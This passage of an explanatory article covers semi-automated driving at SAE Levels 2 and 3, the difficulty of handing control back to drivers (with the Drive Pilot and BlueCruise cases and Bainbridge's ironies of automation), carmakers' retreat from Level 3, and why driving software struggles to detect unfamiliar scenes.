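# Semi-automated driving and the difficulty of handing control back to a human

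## What the car does and what the driver does at levels 2 and 3

In semi-automated driving, software drives a car for part of a journey and a person in the driving seat deals with whatever the software cannot. Aircraft autopilots and power-plant controls divide the work in much the same way, but their operators are trained professionals, while cars have brought the arrangement to the general public. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025), a review from Virginia Tech, puts worldwide sales of cars with the most common form of semi-automated driving at 11.2 million in 2020.

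The most common form of semi-automated driving is Level 2, or partial automation, in which the car steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and step in when needed, without waiting for a prompt. Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot are Level 2 systems. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. Level 3 is much rarer, and by mid-2025 only three makers had sold it: Honda in Japan from 2021, Mercedes-Benz in Germany from 2022 and later in California and Nevada, and BMW in Germany from 2024. Both levels depend on the handover, the transfer of control from the car to the driver.

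### The parts of driving

The level numbers come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard known as J3016. SAE, a professional body for vehicle and aerospace engineers, issued the first edition in 2014, and the April 2021 edition was still its latest in 2026. ISO/SAE's technically equivalent *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is also still in force, though a successor is in committee draft.

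J3016 divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into six subtasks. The first two are steering and controlling speed. The next two are spotting and classifying what is on the road while preparing to respond, and carrying out the response. The last two are planning manoeuvres, such as when to overtake, and making the car conspicuous with lights, horn or gestures. The list excludes choosing a destination or route, because the standard treats that as the user's job even when navigation software helps.

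The J3016 levels depend only on a coarser split of the driving task, plus one more duty called the fallback. The fallback is what someone or something must do when the automation cannot carry on, because a part has failed or the car is leaving the conditions it can handle. This is a separate ability from normal driving, so a car may manage an entire normal motorway journey and still have no safe way to deal with a failed radar.

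| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and car, one each | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2, partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | Car | Car | Driver, when the car signals | Set conditions |
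| 4, high automation | Car | Car | Car | Set conditions |
| 5, full automation | Car | Car | Car | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

The table slightly simplifies Level 2, because a Level 2 car does detect and respond to some things, such as a slower car ahead. But there are events it cannot recognise or respond to, so the driver remains fully responsible for watching the road. Automatic emergency braking does not raise a car's level, because it acts only momentarily and does not change the driver's role.

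The levels in J3016 describe how driving duties are divided between the car and the driver, and a higher level does not imply a better or more technically sophisticated system. Driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed airport tracks for decades count as Level 4, but a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather would be much harder to build. A level applies to the system in use rather than to the whole car. BMW's 7 Series offers both a Level 2 and a Level 3 system, and the driver's duties depend on which one is on.

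The manufacturer assigns a system's level according to the roles it intended for the system and the driver, and SAE holds that no set of tests could settle the level conclusively. The standard therefore still calls a Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep the "fallback-ready user". The table records what designers count on people to do, and it takes experiments and crash reports to find out whether people actually do it.

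### Where the automation works, and what happens at the edge

The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the system. One domain might be motorways in slow traffic and fair weather with good lane markings, and another might be a military base in daylight at up to 25 mph. All of a domain's conditions must hold at once. A Level 3 or 4 system must also not switch on outside its domain, and it must detect when the car is about to leave it. J3016 does not require this at Level 2, where the driver decides whether using the system is appropriate.

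The boundary of a system's operating domain can be blurry. J3016 gives the example of a Level 3 motorway system that needs visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system relies on its digital map and the vehicle ahead until they reappear. The lines then fade again for longer, and the system prompts the driver to take over. The two stretches differ only in how long the lines stay faded, so the system has to determine when the fading has lasted long enough to require the driver.

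A takeover request is the car's signal for the driver to resume driving (SAE calls it a "request to intervene"). Under J3016, a Level 3 car is expected to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after giving it. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic action to reach a safer state, usually by stopping. According to Hua and colleagues, Honda's system can change lanes to reach the shoulder where there is one, while the Mercedes and BMW systems stop in their current lane.

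SAE calls a stable, stopped state a "minimal risk condition" and requires cars to be able to reach one unaided only from Level 4 upwards. Some Level 3 cars can do so in some places, but the driver remains the intended fallback. When a Level 3 car halts in its lane after the driver fails to respond to a takeover request, SAE calls that a "failure mitigation strategy" and classes it as a function of the vehicle, outside the automated driving system. This distinction shows that a Level 3 design relies first on the driver, with the stop as a backup in case the driver does not take over.

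### Handovers with and without a request

At Level 2 the driver must notice when the car is drifting, failing to slow, or heading for something its sensors have missed, because only the driver can be relied on to do so. Level 2 cars do give warnings. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, filmed twelve people driving a Tesla Model S on public roads in England, and in roughly eight hours the car twice displayed an instruction to take over immediately. But drivers cannot count on such a warning, because the definition of Level 2 does not guarantee one. Banks and colleagues call the person in this role a "driver monitor", someone who no longer drives but has not become a passenger. They worry that drivers will gradually stop monitoring as well, which Level 2 systems cannot support.

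At Level 3 the maker undertakes that the car will ask the driver to take over in time. J3016 compares the driver's changed duty to that of people in a building with a fire alarm, who don't have to watch the alarm but must be in a state to notice it. The standard calls this receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring, which is why a Level 3 driver may watch a film but may not sleep.

A Level 3 system does not request a takeover every time the driver needs to act. Under J3016, the driver is expected to react without a request to a failure that a person would plainly feel, such as a burst tyre dragging the car to one side. More important, a system that misjudges a scene and detects no error sends no request, and the driver may be looking at a phone, as the standard allows. Engineers call this a silent failure. An attentive Level 2 driver has some chance of catching one, but that chance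 is lost at Level 3 because the driver is free to stop watching the road.

### One Level 3 handover, second by second

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is an example of requested handover in a car that people could buy. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶*, 2026), it ran only on congested stretches of motorway with high-precision maps, in daylight and fine weather, at no more than 64 km/h. Mercedes has since left it out of the new S-Class because too few buyers had a use for it. The sequence below follows Hua and colleagues.

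In a traffic jam that meets all these conditions, the driver presses one of two identical buttons on the steering wheel rim, at the ten o'clock and two o'clock positions. The instrument display confirms that the system is on, and lights on the wheel turn turquoise. In California and Nevada, marker lamps on the outside of the car also turn turquoise to show other road users that the automation is driving. The driver may now look away from the road, while a camera above the instruments keeps checking that the driver's head and both eyes are visible.

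Some minutes later, it becomes clear that a crash caused the jam and left vehicles stopped in the lane. J3016 gives a crash scene as an example of something a Level 3 traffic-jam system cannot drive through.

When Drive Pilot issues a takeover request, a message appears on the instrument display and the central screen, red lights come on at the steering wheel, a chime sounds and the seatbelt tightens. Combining sight, sound and touch makes it less likely that a driver absorbed in a video will miss every signal. Hua and colleagues do not give a second-by-second timeline, so it is unclear how much the signals build up over time.

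The car keeps driving for ten seconds after the takeover request. These ten seconds, which match a United Nations rule for such systems, are the driver's time budget, which runs from the request until the automation stops driving or the car reaches the hazard. In that time the driver has to look up, work out what is happening, decide what to do and begin steering or braking. At a constant 60 km/h, the car would travel about 167 metres. If the driver responds, the handover is complete and the driver steers around the wreckage.

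If the driver has not taken over after ten seconds, the car switches on its hazard lights, brakes to a stop in its lane and contacts the emergency services. It cannot pull over to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane is tolerable in a jam, where the traffic behind is also crawling, but it would be far worse on an open motorway at night.

### The same hazard at Level 2

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Level 2 car approaching a stationary vehicle in its lane. At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise engaged in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had just seen the Honda and swerved around it.

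In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver, who was following directions to a charging station, looked at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. He glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in all. The car's driver monitoring system, which uses a camera and software to estimate whether a driver is attentive, rated him as attentive and gave no alert. Neither he nor the car braked or steered. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), and the Honda's driver died.

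At that speed, a car covers about 167 metres in five seconds, the same distance Drive Pilot would cover at 60 km/h in its ten-second window. The Ford's driver also had that distance in which to react, but he got no signal to do so.

The car did not respond partly because Ford had designed BlueCruise's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph. Ford did this because at long range the sensors might mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car and make the car brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph threshold. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but did not activate. The module that would have shown whether the sensors had picked up the Honda saved no data from the crash, so the NTSB could not determine exactly what the car had detected.

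J3016 makes the driver responsible for watching for stopped vehicles, so the car broke no rule by giving no warning. But even when duties are clearly divided, a task can be left undone. The NTSB listed the driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation first in its finding of probable cause. It also listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor, and criticised Ford's design on several counts.

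The comparison makes Level 3 look somewhat better than it is. Drive Pilot would not have been available on that road at that hour, because the traffic was too fast and it was dark. Much of its users' protection came from the small domain, which kept speeds low enough for ten seconds to be useful and for a stop in lane to be survivable. BlueCruise offered help across far more of the driving that people do, but it did so by leaving the hardest part of the watching to them.

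At Level 2, the driver must stay alert for rare events that the car may miss without warning. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching the road, but the car must detect trouble early enough for someone who has been doing something else to look up, understand the scene and act. Designers have to make one of these arrangements work with ordinary drivers or remove the need for a driver.

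## Deciding which work goes to the machine and which to the human

Long before cars could steer themselves, engineers had to decide whether a person, a machine, or both should do each job in a system. They call this function allocation, and Levels 2 and 3 are two ways of doing it for driving. The choice affects how often the driver has to step in and what the driver is doing just before that.

### Three ways of dividing the work

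The oldest method gives each job to whichever of the two does it better. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) reprints the list that the American psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951. Fitts's group judged people better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts and exercising judgement; and machines better at fast and precise responses, repetitive work, calculation and doing many things at once. In a car, this would mean that the machine keeps the lane and the person handles unusual situations, which is roughly how Levels 2 and 3 work.

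Parts of the list are out of date. Fitts's group compared people with the machines of 1951, and a car's cameras and software now routinely recognise patterns of light. A more lasting objection, which Merat and Louw take from several critics, is that the list treats the division of work as fixed and ignores context. A driver may be good at improvising a way around a crash scene after twenty minutes of steering but poor at it after twenty minutes of watching a film, because the division of work affects how well the driver can do the task.

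A second method is to automate whatever engineers know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Few designers would defend this as a principle, but it happens when each new function goes into the machine as soon as it works. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case against it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial process plants. She warned that this approach can leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them.

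The third method, which researchers set out in 2000, splits a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the choosing stage, a machine might offer options, act unless the person vetoes it, or act alone. A collision warning automates the analysis and leaves the choice to the driver, while adaptive cruise control chooses a speed and applies it. Designers then judge each proposed division of work by its likely effect on the person's workload, awareness, skill and readiness to check the machine, and by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

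The SAE levels reduce all this to one scale, and some specialists think such scales do harm. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) calls the US road-safety regulator's levels a liability for both design and regulation. Some evidence from aviation supports this view. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that wrote rigid automation levels into their procedures and later dropped them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which do not fit a single ranking.

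### Why the leftover work is so hard

Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. But the designer can make errors too, and the operator still has to do whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. That tends to mean handling abnormal cases, because those are the hardest to specify, so the operator the designer distrusted is left with the most difficult part of the job.

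Taking over a process requires practised physical skill. An experienced operator moves it to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots the target in both directions. But this skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may have become a beginner again. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a takeover is needed, so the operator then needs more skill than usual.

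The operator also needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible for people. She argued from vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, the operator cannot check those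 decisions as the computer makes them.

Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. A controller can hold the readings steady while a problem grows, until it can no longer compensate, and by then the problem may be out of control. Automatic steering could similarly mask a car's slow pull to one side until the driver suddenly had to correct for all of it. This is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

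Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop automatically. Where the process can run unattended for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and take over. For somewhat faster failures, drills on a realistic simulator can help the person gain time. A failure that unfolds within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She also observed that the most successful automation, which seldom needs human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

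This argument applies only partly to cars. Most drivers still do much of their driving by hand, so their skill should fade more slowly than a plant operator's, and a road gives them more to look at than a steady dial. But they get almost no training in supervising automation, and they have much less time to respond when it fails. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, which introduces an article he wrote with Steve Casner and Edwin Hutchins, Norman (2016) places the greatest danger partway through the transition from manual to automated cars. An airline pilot at cruising height often has minutes to understand a fault. The Ford driver in San Antonio had seconds, and by Bainbridge's rule a failure that leaves so little time needs an automatic response.

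### When a better machine brings no gain

Simple arithmetic shows how the problem could cancel out improvements in the machine. A machine error is "unprotected" if the driver misses it. The average distance between unprotected errors is the average distance between machine errors divided by the share of those errors that the driver misses. The figures below are invented.

| The machine makes one error every | The driver misses | One unprotected error every |
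|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 km |
| 10,000 km | 1 in 10 | 100,000 km |
| 10,000 km | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 km |
| 1,000,000 km | all of them | 1,000,000 km |

From the first row to the second, the machine gets a hundred times better, but the driver gets a hundred times worse at catching its errors, so the road is no safer. A driver could plausibly get that much worse. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year with the first machine has to correct it 150 times, or about three times a week, and would be foolish to look away. The second machine errs only three times in two years, so its driver gets almost no practice at catching errors and has little reason to expect one on any given day.

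The third row shows that a better machine can still improve safety, as long as the driver's performance falls by less than the machine's improves. The last row shows that the harm from an inattentive driver is limited, because the driver can at worst miss every error. A machine that errs once in a million kilometres with its driver asleep is as safe as the combination in the third row and ten times safer than either of the first two. On these assumptions, the dangerous range is in the middle, where the machine is good enough for drivers to stop checking it but still needs them to check.

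The arithmetic treats all errors as equally serious and equally easy to catch, but engineers probably fix the simple errors first, so those that remain may be harder for the driver too. Merat and Louw also note that safety may suffer when a person takes control from a system that was handling the situation adequately.

### Testing the assumption

The sum gives this result only if people get worse at catching errors as the machine does more of the work or fails less often. Bainbridge asserted that operators will not monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period, which is a claim about reliability. The main pooled evidence is instead about the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does.

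That evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, and Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend its conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The "lumberjack effect" is their name for the idea that more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated the ranks with performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The second figure is based on nine experiments, five of which pointed clearly to worse recovery.

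The trade-off looked sharpest where automation moved from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. The correlation with recovery there was −0.90, although few of the experiments that spanned this change measured recovery. If the result holds for cars, Level 2 cars are already past the point where recovery gets much worse, because they choose and carry out their own steering and braking from moment to moment.

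Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that any of this applies to realistic work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In another of the four, air traffic controllers showed no effect of automation. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator. More automation made no difference to the operators' routine performance or workload, and it improved their awareness of the situation.

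These results are a weaker rebuttal than they first appear. Of the experiments with non-students that Jamieson and Skraaning tabulate, including their own, only the one with air traffic controllers has a result for recovery after a breakdown. Recovery is the half of the trade-off that matters most for safety. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports their simulator work in full. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulation and its measures had not properly tested the effect.

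The dispute matters less for cars than for power stations. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis can support predictions about simple work settings. Driving is not simple, but most drivers have had less preparation for supervising automation than the students had, and unlike nuclear operators, they aren't licensed for it.

An experiment by Merat and Louw's own group gives more direct evidence. Volunteers did two drives in a simulator, and the automation failed without warning in both. During one drive they had to read messages on road signs, which kept their eyes on the road as Level 2 requires. During the other they also did a visual search task on a low screen near the gear lever, as a Level 3 driver might. With the extra task, they took longer to regain control and strayed out of their lane significantly more often.

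The experiment shows that letting the driver look away has a drawback, but not how much worse a driver becomes as a Level 2 system improves, since that depends on how attention changes over months of ownership. The evidence supports the sum's assumption that drivers miss more errors as the system improves, at least for people without specialist training. It gives no reason to think that this exactly cancels the system's improvement, and the hundredfold rise in missed errors is only an illustration.

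### Four ways to divide the driving

The most cautious option is to have the human drive while the machine watches for danger and intervenes when necessary, as with automatic emergency braking or a system that nudges a drifting car back into its lane. The machine does the tedious watching because it does not get bored. The driver stays involved and is still steering if the machine misses something. However, the driver gets no rest, and people will soon switch off a system that annoys them by braking for shadows. Merat and Louw count emergency braking and electronic stability control among the systems that help reduce crashes.

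Level 2 reverses this arrangement, so that the machine drives and the person monitors it. Banks and colleagues call this monitoring the largest single problem of function allocation in vehicle automation. The case for Level 2 is that two imperfect watchers may be better than one, and that it works on far more roads than a Level 3 system could. This depends on the driver continuing to watch, even though the design gives the driver less and less to do.

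Level 3 doesn't require drivers to monitor continuously, which answers Bainbridge's strongest objection. But they may still have to take over suddenly, and because they are no longer watching, they may not notice a failure that the system misses. Level 3 therefore makes the most sense in conditions like slow traffic jams, where the system can detect nearly all of its problems early.

The remaining option is to skip to Level 4, where the car needs nobody in the driving seat to take over. Google's self-driving project, now the company Waymo, chose this after testing a motorway system in the early 2010s that relied on the driver to take over. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that video from the cars had shown people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph (90 km/h). He said they found it hard to take over because they had lost track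 of what was happening around them. The company stopped developing features that depended on the driver in this way.

Google's trial used its own volunteers, so it proves little about how common such behaviour is. Google also had less to lose than a carmaker, since it had no model range that needed a new feature every year. Still, its reasoning matches the bottom row of the table. If the driver is going to stop watching anyway, the machine has to be good enough to drive alone. This approach means a long wait for a system that works in fewer places and needs duplicate steering, brakes and power supplies. Hard cases also remain, and Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff with some of them.

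### Who answers for the driving

A maker choosing among these options also chooses who will be responsible when something goes wrong. Merat and Louw distinguish responsibility (who is accountable for a task) from authority (what each party is allowed to do). A problem arises when the law holds a person responsible for something they cannot keep doing, such as watching a machine for hours when it almost never fails.

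At Level 2, the driver is legally driving throughout and is usually the first to be held responsible for a crash. The manufacturer may still be liable if the product is defective.

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow Level 3 driving. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay ready to take over, and must do so without delay when the system signals them to or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving. Whoever switches the system on still counts as the driver while the car drives itself, but may avoid blame for a crash if they used it as intended. The vehicle's registered keeper remains liable to victims even without fault. Insurance normally covers this liability, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A 2021 law allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas, with a "technical supervisor" in place of a driver.

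Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in relieving the person in the driver's seat of legal responsibility. Its test is whether a car can drive itself safely and legally with nobody monitoring it in order to intervene, rather than which SAE level it meets. A company must be answerable for how each authorised car drives. The person in the seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. That protection ends if the car signals the user to take over and they fail to do so within the time allowed. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

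Both laws make it more reasonable for drivers to look away, but also more expensive for the maker when they do. This gives makers an incentive to build very capable systems and keep calling them Level 2. Mercedes-Benz's newest system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, handles city traffic and changes lanes by itself, and Mercedes markets it as "Level 2++", a label that SAE does not use. heise's *Autonomous Driving* notes that the driver remains fully responsible for it. If drivers relax as machines improve, they will be responsible for errors that they are less and less likely to catch.

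### The retreat from Level 3

Stellantis, the maker of Jeep and Ram, described its first Level 3 system as ready in February 2025 but had shelved it by August. BNN Bloomberg's *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes a spokesperson citing "limited market demand". Three people familiar with the project also mentioned high costs and technological challenges, and did not expect the system to reach customers. The company told The Spokesman-Review that it would launch the system once the market became more receptive.

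In February 2026, BMW was reported to be dropping Level 3 from the updated 7 Series. According to Heise, BMW's reasons were limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. The option had cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* adds that the system needed expensive lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. BMW's newer Level 2 motorway assistant costs €1,450 on the iX3 and allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, provided the driver keeps watching the road.

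Mercedes had already dropped Drive Pilot for lack of buyers, even after raising the system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h at the end of 2024. The company told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the system's value to customers and US regulation, which requires approval state by state. It is still developing a Level 3 system, now for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), alongside a Level 4 robotaxi.

None of these companies publicly cited drivers' inability to take back control safely as a reason for the retreat. The technological challenges that the Stellantis sources mentioned may or may not have included this problem. It would therefore be wrong to present the retreat as an admission that Bainbridge was right.

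The difficulty of handovers may still have played an indirect part. Low speed limits made Level 3 handovers safer but also made the feature useless for most of a motorway journey, which may explain some of the weak demand. This is an inference, and sensors and regulation also held speeds down. Whatever its motive, BMW is replacing a system that let drivers look away at up to 60 km/h with one that works at more than twice that speed but needs their attention.

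Other carmakers are moving towards eyes-off driving. Volkswagen plans to put Level 3 in customers' cars in China in the second half of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*. Volkswagen is developing the software with the Chinese firm Horizon Robotics. S&P Global reports that Ford intends to offer optional Level 3 on certain highways by 2028.

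General Motors plans to launch its system in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV, and then extend it to pickups and other high-selling models. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that the system will work on highways first. It will use cameras, radar and lidar, and the vehicle will have duplicate steering, braking and power systems. GM's test vehicles had covered more than five million miles on US roads in eight months. The company has not announced a price.

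Mobility Engineering's *GM Announces SAE Level 3 Autonomy and SDV Technology* called the system Level 3, as did most of the press. In October 2026 Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, rejected that label. Walford reports that Anderson sees a gap between systems that need a ready human and those that do not, and that GM means to skip the gap. Of these makers, GM has come closest to publicly objecting to the Level 3 handover itself, though Anderson was also promoting a product two years from sale.

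According to earlier reports, a person would still have to drive on exit ramps and complicated city streets. The system could still be Level 4, since a Level 4 highway system may offer control back to the driver at the exit. But to qualify, GM's car would have to stop safely by itself whenever the driver was asleep as the car approached the exit.

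## Getting the car to recognise a situation it cannot handle

Before a car can stop by itself or ask its driver to take over, its software must detect that something is wrong. This is fairly easy when a sensor fails or the road is missing from the map, but much harder in a silent failure, when every sensor works and the software has misread the scene.

Many of the hard scenes are ill-defined, meaning that nobody could fully specify the relevant facts, the applicable rule or the right goal in advance. Half a century ago, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, disputed the common assumption that computers cope badly with such situations.

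### What makes a situation ill-defined

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists the conditions a problem is supposed to meet to count as well structured. There must be a definite, mechanical test for any proposed solution. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between, along with the possible moves and any knowledge it might gain. If the problem involves acting in the world, the representation must predict the effects of each action with complete accuracy. All of this must take a practicable amount of computing.

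Even chess does not meet all the criteria for a well-structured problem. A best move exists in principle, but a program can only estimate it, and the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. Designing a house meets almost none of the criteria. Simon concluded that well-structured problems hardly ever occur in the world, and that people give problems their structure when they prepare them for a solver. The boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems also moves as computers improve, because what counts as practicable depends on the solver's power.

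Simon saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems would need a new kind of method. *The Structure of Ill-Structured* re-examined this claim after more than 40 years of further research and supports it, with the qualification that the same principles apply differently as problems lose structure. But a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second, so it has far less time to revise a decision than an architect has to redraw a plan. Simon was also writing about solving such problems, whereas a car that relies on a human must in addition detect that it is failing to solve one.

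Engineers first have difficulty specifying what the car should do. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to write down. They trace it to the unpredictability of the surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the machine taking over decisions that used to rest on human judgement. For example, a designer may intend the car to "drive carefully past roadworks", but has to express this in terms the software can compute.

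The software may, for example, have no category for an armchair lying in the road, and no way to estimate whether it will move or how much damage it would do.

In a work zone, it is often unclear which markings apply, because the old painted lines may point one way and the cones another. Ford's BlueCruise can respond to parts of such a scene without responding to the roadworks themselves. According to the NTSB, a work zone does not by itself switch off the hands-free mode, though closed or narrowed lanes usually do. If the lanes stay open and only the speed limit drops, the system carries on as before unless the driver has turned on a function that follows speed limits.

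A police officer directing traffic can override a red light or send the car down a road that is not on its route. The officer's wave may also be meant for the driver behind.

### Limits the car can check and limits it must infer

A partial solution is to limit the car's operational design domain to exclude places where such scenes are common. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI fails to deliver?* describes how software can monitor the domain's conditions during the drive and react when one is no longer met.

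A car can recognise a situation it cannot handle well enough when it can measure the relevant condition, for example by comparing its speed with a limit or its position with a map. Rain is harder, because a sensor can detect water on the windscreen but somebody has to decide how much is too much. In Uber's test cars in Arizona in 2018, the software would switch on only on a route that Uber had already mapped, but the person in the driving seat had to apply the rule against driving in heavy rain or snow.

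No instrument measures whether a scene is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a European car's sign detector meeting a Chinese traffic sign. The camera works and the picture is sharp, but the sign is unlike anything the engineers planned for. Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to spot such inputs automatically, usually by estimating how much they differ from the system's training data. According to the paper, it has to work at several levels, including how road users interact as well as what individual objects look like. A person in uniform and a green traffic light are both familiar, but a person in uniform standing in front of a green light with one hand raised may not be.

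Unfamiliarity is also different from danger, so even a perfect novelty detector would raise some needless alarms and miss some hazards. It would flag a harmless car with a strange paint job, and it would miss a child running out from behind a van because that hazard is familiar.

### Why confidence scores stay high

The way the software calculates its confidence makes it difficult to use low confidence as the signal to call for help. A typical image classifier gives each category on its list a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

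Many classifiers use a function called softmax to convert raw scores into confidence percentages. Suppose a classifier can only label objects as cars, pedestrians or signs, and a real car scores 8, 3 and 1 on them. Softmax gives "car" a confidence of 99.2%. An armchair then scores 4, −1 and −3. Every raw score is four points lower, which suggests that none of the labels fits well. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same for both objects, so it also labels the armchair a car with 99.2% confidence.

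*Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes the same failure in the systems that locate objects around a car. They may miss a dead animal on the road or something flying towards the vehicle, or label it as a known object with an overconfident score. Their confidence can also change sharply between video frames that a person could not tell apart. In an example from Burton and colleagues, a system rates part of one frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian, but in the next frame it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

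One remedy, MaxLogit, skips the percentages and uses the highest raw score, which would separate the car's 8 from the armchair's 4. But *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows MaxLogit and another established method wrongly flagging tree trunks in dense forest as anomalies. The paper's own technique avoids those errors in the scenes it displays, and picks out armchairs, fallen branches, packages and yoga mats. This is progress, but a research benchmark does not measure how often the alarm would go off in a year of driving.

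A novelty detector also depends on the input it receives from earlier stages. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a vision system set to look for lanes and the vehicle ahead may never pick out a strange object, in which case the detector cannot flag it.

According to *2COOOL* (2025), a paper for a workshop on unexpected road hazards, most autonomous vehicles still operated on the assumption that the road would resemble their training data. The paper also describes novelty as a continuum, which would mean that someone has to choose how novel a situation must be before the car reacts.

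### Misses and false alarms

Designers can make a detector miss fewer dangers by making it more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. Because dangerous scenes are rare, most of the alarms can be false even when the detector is very good.

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of dangerous scenes and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe ones. In a million scenes, it will catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms in the 999,900 safe ones. Only 99 of the car's roughly 1,099 requests for help, or 9%, are therefore justified. In general, the share of justified requests is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of scenes that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous scenes caught and *f* the share of safe scenes that trigger a false alarm.

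The table shows what might happen as designers make the same detector less sensitive. The rates are again invented.

| Dangers caught | False-alarm rate | Missed dangers per million scenes | False alarms per million scenes | Requests that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 30 | 10 | 88% |

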